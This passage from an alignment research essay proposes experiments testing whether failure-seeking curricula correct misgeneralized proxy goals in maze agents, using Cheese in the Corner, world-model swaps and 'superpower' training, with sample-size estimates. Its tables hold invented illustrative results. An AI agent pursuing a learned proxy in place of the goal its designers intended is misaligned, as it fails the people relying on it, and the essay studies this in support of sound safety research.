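- **Intent-inference view.** Broad competence lowers q, even when agents meet goals and instructions that never came up in training.

### Crossing the curriculum with distinguishing levels

The most direct experiment is to train four groups of mice, two with domain randomization and two with a curriculum such as ACCEL. For each method, one group trains only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, while the other gets a maze with the cheese elsewhere about once in a thousand. All the mice then take the same test, in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

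When the cheese is always in the corner, the curriculum cannot penalize the proxy goal of reaching the corner. If the curriculum makes these mice reach the empty corner more often in the test, it has produced the effect Ngo and colleagues warn about.

Here are some invented results for the share of test runs that end at the corner, assuming k is 0.6 after domain randomization and 0.9 after the curriculum.

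| | No distinguishing mazes | One maze in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Curriculum, on the skill-only view | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Curriculum, on the correction view | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Both views predict that the rate would rise from 0.54 to 0.81 with no distinguishing mazes, so that result would not show which view is right. The experiment would still test an assumption behind the worry, that skill from a curriculum helps an agent reach its proxy. If the rate stayed at 0.54, the case for the worry would be much weaker. The two views make different predictions once a few distinguishing mazes are present.

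Abdel Sadek and colleagues have run all four combinations, but their mice already navigated so well that a curriculum could add little skill. Their grids were small, and each square had a 25% chance of being a wall. A better test would use larger mazes with long corridors, hard enough that a mouse trained with domain randomization reaches the corner only about 60% of the time. The share of distinguishing mazes must also be low enough for domain randomization to leave the proxy goal in place. In CoinRun, for example, the 2% that Langosco and colleagues tried would already be too high.

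If ACCEL's edits can move the cheese, the curriculum will create distinguishing mazes in the groups that should have none, which could spoil the experiment. Keys and Chests is a poor choice of environment for a similar reason. Even its ordinary levels sometimes have layouts that put a key-hoarding mouse at a serious disadvantage, so training on them can discourage the proxy goal.

The test mazes need open routes to both the cheese and the corner. In the generators that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of mazes when it was in the corner, but in only about 7% when it could be anywhere. If blocked mazes were included, mice would seem worse at finding corners than at finding cheese.

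Harder mazes might also change q, so researchers should estimate q from choices between two targets and not from proxy attainment alone. They should also train a fifth group on easy random mazes, as Gilewicz and colleagues did with easy terrain, to account for the effect of an easy start.

### Comparing agents with equal skill

A curriculum may bring a mouse to a given level of skill in a third of the usual training steps. If researchers compare mice after the same number of steps, they compare a good navigator with a poor one. They could instead stop training each mouse when it succeeds in, say, 80% of mazes with a single target, then give it mazes with both targets and record which one it heads for.

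On the skill-only view, the two groups should have the same q, because the curriculum only helped the mice learn the skill sooner. On the correction view, mice from the curriculum should have a lower q at the same k.

This comparison does not require knowing h, the relative harm of reaching the proxy. The average value of a run is k[1 − (1 + h)q], so when two groups have the same k, the one with the lower q does better whatever h is. If k is 0.8 in both groups and q is 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second, the first group's average is higher by 0.32(1 + h), which grows with h.

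Researchers should match the mice by their performance in separate test mazes rather than by their reward during training. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents in an 8-by-8 grid to reach whichever square was requested. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their random choices. Their training performance was similar, but their success in evaluation ranged from about 26% to 67%.

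Chance can also distort the matching. In a test of 256 mazes, a mouse with a true success rate of 80% will usually score between 75% and 85%. Stopping at the first score above 80% tends to select mice that scored above their true rate by luck, and a group tested more often has more chances to pass this way. To prevent this, researchers could test both groups on the same schedule and confirm each result on fresh mazes. They should also match the mice on finding corners as well as cheese, and report how many never reached the required score, since leaving these mice out could bias the comparison.

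Mice with equal skill may have trained on very different numbers of distinguishing mazes. In 300 million steps of domain randomization, a mouse would train on about 2.3 million mazes. If one in a thousand were distinguishing, it would meet only about 2,300 of them. In 100 million steps of a curriculum where half the mazes were distinguishing, it would meet about 390,000.

An extra control group could show whether this exposure explains the whole effect. Each mouse in the group would train on the exact list of mazes that the curriculum had chosen for another mouse. It would get the same number of distinguishing mazes, but the curriculum would not have chosen them in response to that mouse's failures. If its q fell just as far, exposure to distinguishing mazes would explain the effect, and seeking out failures would matter only as a way to find those mazes.

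### Following a known proxy goal through training

An agent that trains from scratch develops its skill and its goal together, so it is hard to see what changes an existing goal. Researchers could instead start with a mouse trained only with cheese in the corner, until it heads for the corner almost every time but still often gets lost. They would make two copies, continue training one with a curriculum and the other with domain randomization, and pause every few million steps to estimate q and k.

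On the skill-only view, k rises and q stays flat. If k rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while q stayed at 0.9, the share of runs ending at the corner would rise from 0.45 to 0.81. On the correction view, k rises but q falls. The graph would show whether q falls early enough to prevent a period when the mouse is skilled but still has the wrong goal. The copy trained with domain randomization is needed because extra training alone might change q.

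Researchers could make such starting agents with the public code from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which trained its agents on a known first goal.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, reported in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They removed the inner walls from Cheese in the Corner. In each episode, they placed the cheese at a random square with a fixed probability, and otherwise in the corner. They tested probabilities of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each with three discount factors, and trained 14 or 15 agents per combination.

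The mice tended to keep one strategy for a long time and then abruptly switch to another:

1. Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. Head for the corner, but pass through the cheese if it lies on a shortest route there.
3. Go straight to the cheese.

Mice in some settings skipped the middle strategy. One of the example runs would have produced a corner-seeking mouse if it had been stopped after about 2,000 updates, but it went on to produce a cheese-seeking one.

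A flat line for q is therefore weak evidence that the goal will never change, and widely spaced tests could miss how a change happens. These experiments don't show whether the skill or the goal changes first, because reaching a corner in an empty room takes almost no skill. They also used a fixed mixture of levels rather than a curriculum.

Elliott and colleagues also offer a theory of when such switches happen, based on an idealized form of Bayesian learning. In this theory, a simple strategy with high regret can win at first, but a more complex strategy with low regret takes over once the learner has seen enough episodes. The switch comes at n*, where:

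n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) ÷ (difference in regret)

They estimated the complexity of the middle strategy at about 126 and that of the cheese-seeking strategy at about 329, a difference of 203. If corner-seeking has an average regret only 0.01 higher than cheese-seeking, the formula predicts a switch at roughly 250,000 episodes. If a curriculum replays enough distinguishing mazes to raise the regret difference to 0.1, the predicted switch comes at about 20,000 episodes.

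The proposed experiment could test whether curricula make the change in goal happen earlier by roughly this factor. The numbers are only illustrative, since complexity depends on the mazes, and nobody has worked out exactly how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training.

The biggest practical risk is a bad estimate of regret, which could make the curriculum discard the distinguishing mazes. Then q would stay flat because the search failed rather than because the goal resists correction. Running the experiment with exact regret as well would tell these two causes apart.

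### Swapping world models

Ngo and colleagues' argument is about an agent that plans with separate world and reward models. Researchers could test it by saving both models before and after a curriculum, then running the same planning procedure with all four pairings of a world model and a reward model.

In the invented example used earlier for the harm of extra skill, a curriculum raised k from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowered q from 0.8 to 0.5. If k depends only on the world model and q only on the reward model, the four agents would reach the proxy at these rates:

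| | Old world model | New world model |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| New reward model | 0.25 | 0.475 |

With the new world model and the old reward model, the extra skill alone raises proxy attainment from 0.40 to 0.76. Replacing the old reward model as well shows how much of that increase the change of goal undoes. On the skill-only view, the choice of reward model would make almost no difference, whereas on the correction view, agents with the new reward model would rarely go to the proxy.

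The agent in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) could be a good test bed. It first learns a model of how its environment changes, then learns a separate reward model from a person's feedback, and plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward over a fixed number of steps. While giving feedback, the person sees hypothetical behaviour that the reward model scores very high or very low. Researchers could use such examples to check which goal the reward model has learnt before the agent acts on it. If a hypothetical visit to an empty corner gets a top score, the reward model has learnt the proxy.

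No one appears to have tried the swap, and it may be difficult. In PlaNet, the planning agent that Ngo and colleagues discuss, the reward model takes as input a compressed internal description of the scene. Another agent's network would encode the same scene differently, so a transplanted reward model would receive meaningless input. For the swap to work, both agents would need to use a common format, such as explicit maps of the walls, the mouse and the cheese.

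Even then, a reward model may work well only with the world model it came with. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) uses a simple shooting game to explain why. A flawed world model predicts scenes that could never occur in the game, and ordinary training data contain no rewards for such scenes. In the paper's experiments, planning with a flawed world model could fail catastrophically even with a perfect reward function, but it succeeded when the reward model accounted for the world model's typical errors.

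A poor world model for the maze might likewise predict two pieces of cheese, or none. If a swapped agent wandered, the cause might be these wrong predictions rather than a lack of skill. Researchers could pair both reward models with a perfect simulator of the maze instead of a learned world model. Any remaining difference in where the agents go would come from the reward models.

Success here would still tell us little about agents such as the CoinRun ones, whose networks have no separate parts to swap.

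### Changing the goal from maze to maze

None of these experiments tests intent inference properly, because the intended goal is always the cheese. A suitable maze would contain cheese, a dish, a key and a chest, with a reward for reaching only one of them. The mouse would learn which one from a written instruction or by watching another mouse. Some mice would train on random mazes and others under a failure-targeted curriculum. The test would then use unfamiliar signals, such as new wordings or a demonstrator that takes detours.

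Researchers would score each mouse on whether it identifies the goal and whether it heads for it. For the first score, they could train part of the mouse's network to predict which object will earn the reward, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the second, they would record which object the mouse heads for. If a mouse identified the goal in 90 of 100 mazes but headed for it in only 55, it would have identified the goal but gone elsewhere in at least 35.

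Both scores should rise as training becomes broader if the intent-inference view is right. If only the identification score rises, the mouse has become better informed but its behavior has not improved, which would support the skill-only view. If neither rises but k does, practice at navigation has not carried over to inferring goals.

*From Language to Goals* (2019) shows that these two abilities can be separated. It trained a network to produce reward functions from written commands to navigate simulated houses and move objects. This worked for new tasks and in houses the network had never seen. A network that went straight from commands to actions did badly and failed to generalize. Researchers can also check whether an explicit reward function picks out the right goal before any agent pursues it. However, the training method required full knowledge of how the environment works, and the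 study was not about failure-targeted curricula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point to a 2023 study by Starace, which used written task descriptions to steer agents towards the correct goal.

A mouse might learn to copy the signal instead of inferring the goal from it. In the sphere world of Shah and colleagues, the partner bot sometimes left partway through an episode, and the agent carried on in the order it had just seen. The agent had only remembered where the partner went, though an observer could easily mistake this for understanding the goal. The agent had also been trained to predict the partner's position, which may have encouraged it to attend to the partner.

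The test therefore needs some mazes where the demonstrator goes to the wrong object and the written instruction is correct, and others where the demonstrator is right and the instruction is wrong. The mouse would also need a way to tell which to trust, such as a small reward for touching the right object early on, because otherwise even a perfect reasoner could only guess.

The identification score can also mislead, because training part of the network to predict the reward may create knowledge that the rest of the network never uses to choose moves. Researchers should train a second group of mice without this extra task and check that they behave the same way.

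### Giving the agent unusual powers

In 2022, a group of alignment researchers suggested occasionally giving agents "superpowers" during training. In a gridworld with a coin, the agent might be able to move the coin, teleport, rewrite any square or walk through walls. It would also have an incentive to explore states where it is unsure of the reward. The idea is that an agent that can easily get what it wants will reveal a wrong goal early, and can then learn that pursuing this goal brings no reward.

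The proposal addresses two ways in which agents learn wrong goals. First, an agent may come to value a means to its goal, as a child who needs money for sweets may end up caring about money itself. If the agent can reach the real goal directly, rewards no longer reinforce the steps on the way. Second, an agent may learn a goal that is only correlated with the right one, and its powers would let it pursue the two separately.

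In the cheese maze, it matters which power the mouse is given. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that can teleport or walk through walls only gets to the corner sooner, and pursuing either goal still earns the same reward. A mouse that can move the cheese can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. It might bring the cheese to itself and earn the reward without going near the corner, or move the cheese away, go to the corner and earn nothing. Moving the cheese resembles the unrestricted edits that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried with ACCEL, except that the agent makes the change.

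Researchers could test the proposal by training mice with powers in some episodes, then testing them both with and without powers. On the correction view, q should be low in both tests. On the skill-only view, q might fall when the mouse has its powers but return to its old value when it doesn't. Teleporting would also make q easier to measure. If a mouse had learnt to teleport anywhere, k would be close to 1, so the share of runs ending at the corner would be close to q.

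Readers of the proposal raised several objections:

- **The agent may not need to hold the powers.** Designers could apply random changes to the training levels instead. The proposers agreed for agents without a world model, though they thought letting the agent find its own difficult cases would scale better.
- **Strong powers may prevent learning.** An agent that can always teleport to the coin has no reason to learn to run or jump, and will fail without its powers.
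- **The agent may learn about the powers instead of the goal.** It might simply learn always to use a certain power, or never to use it. The proposers replied that ordinary episodes, mixed in, would discourage this.
- **Good behaviour may not carry over.** An agent that behaves well at one level of ability, and in a few episodes at a higher one, might not behave well at a vastly higher one.

A control group could test the first objection. Its mice would have no powers, but a program would move the cheese and make other changes at random, as often as the mice with powers did. If both groups ended with the same q, the variety of situations would explain the correction, and the agent's own choices would add nothing.

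The proposers had higher hopes for agents that plan with a world model. Such an agent could use its powers only in imagination, by altering the state that its world model predicts, and learn from a score for the result. This would limit the difference between what the agent practises and what it might do later with greater abilities. But one reader asked how to find the part of a learned world model that corresponds to moving the coin. The proposers suggested pushing the imagined state in random directions. This requires a reliable way to score imagined states, because if the scoring is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong goal in imagination too.

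### How many training runs are enough

Each of these experiments compares groups of agents, but agents trained in the same way can end up with different goals. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that whether a maze agent goes by an object's colour or its shape can change with the random seed. Performance also varies with the seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed significantly (p = 0.0016), though only the seeds differed. With so few runs, an apparent effect of a curriculum could be due to chance.

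Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of runs each group needs:

n = 16s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference researchers want to detect. With n runs per group, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

Assuming q has a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, detecting a change of 0.10 takes 16 × 0.0225 / 0.01 = 36 runs per group, and detecting a change of 0.05 takes 144. Rearranging the formula gives d = 4s/√n, so 8 runs per group, the number Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in Cheese in the Corner, can detect a change of only about 0.21. The rule slightly overstates the chance of detection for small groups, which Lehr puts at 72% with 6 runs and 76% with 10.

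Eight runs may be enough to show that a curriculum corrects a goal almost completely, but they could easily miss a partial correction. Testing each mouse in more mazes would hardly help, because with 256 mazes the sampling error in one mouse's q is already at most about 0.03, much less than the assumed variation between mice.

In the four-group experiment, testing whether the curriculum changes q more when distinguishing mazes are present would take more runs than a simple comparison. The estimate is a difference between two differences, so it has twice the variance, and detecting an extra change of 0.10 would take about 72 runs per group.

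Continuing to train two copies of the same mouse can reduce the number of runs needed. Researchers then measure the difference within each pair, and the 16 in the formula becomes an 8. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the rule gives 8 pairs, though a few more would be wise because the rule underestimates the number needed for small samples. If the copies end up differing as much as unrelated mice would, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs, and 36 pairs are needed.

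The computing time is manageable in small mazes. If runs took as long as those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues in the cheese worlds, four groups of 36 runs would take 144 hours on one graphics processor and four groups of 72 would take 288, compared with about 1,200 for their main experiments. Harder mazes would take longer.

A standard deviation can also be misleading when runs split into two groups. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects are the same. For the two models that generalized best, most of the five runs did well on unfamiliar kinds of image, but one or two did much worse, with a clear gap between the groups. The runs differed only in how the training examples were batched.

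Goals may split in the same way, with some mice always going to the corner and others always to the cheese. An average q of 0.5 would then describe none of them, and it would make more sense to compare the share of mice with each goal. By Lehr's rule, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points could take up to 100 runs per group. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a test's error rates can be inaccurate when the data break its assumptions. Researchers could start with a small trial to estimate s, and should plot every run as well as the average.

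### What each result would favour

| Experiment | Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum crossed with distinguishing levels | The curriculum raises proxy attainment when there are no distinguishing levels, and adding a few barely lowers q | Skill only |
| | Adding a few distinguishing levels sharply lowers q under the curriculum but not under domain randomization | Correction |
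| Equal skill | Both groups have the same q | Skill only |
| | The curriculum group has a lower q | Correction |
| Known proxy goal | k rises and q stays flat, even with exact regret and long training | Skill only |
| | k rises first and q falls later | Correction, but with a risky period in between |
| | q falls before k has risen much | Correction |
| Swapped world models | The new world model raises proxy attainment, whichever reward model the agent has | Skill only |
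| | Agents with the new reward model go to the intended goal, whichever world model they have | Correction |
| Changing goals | Agents identify the goal from unfamiliar signals but still head for the proxy | Skill only |
| | Agents identify the goal from unfamiliar signals and head for it | Intent inference |
| Unusual powers | q is low only when the agent has its powers | Skill only |
| | q is low with and without powers | Correction |
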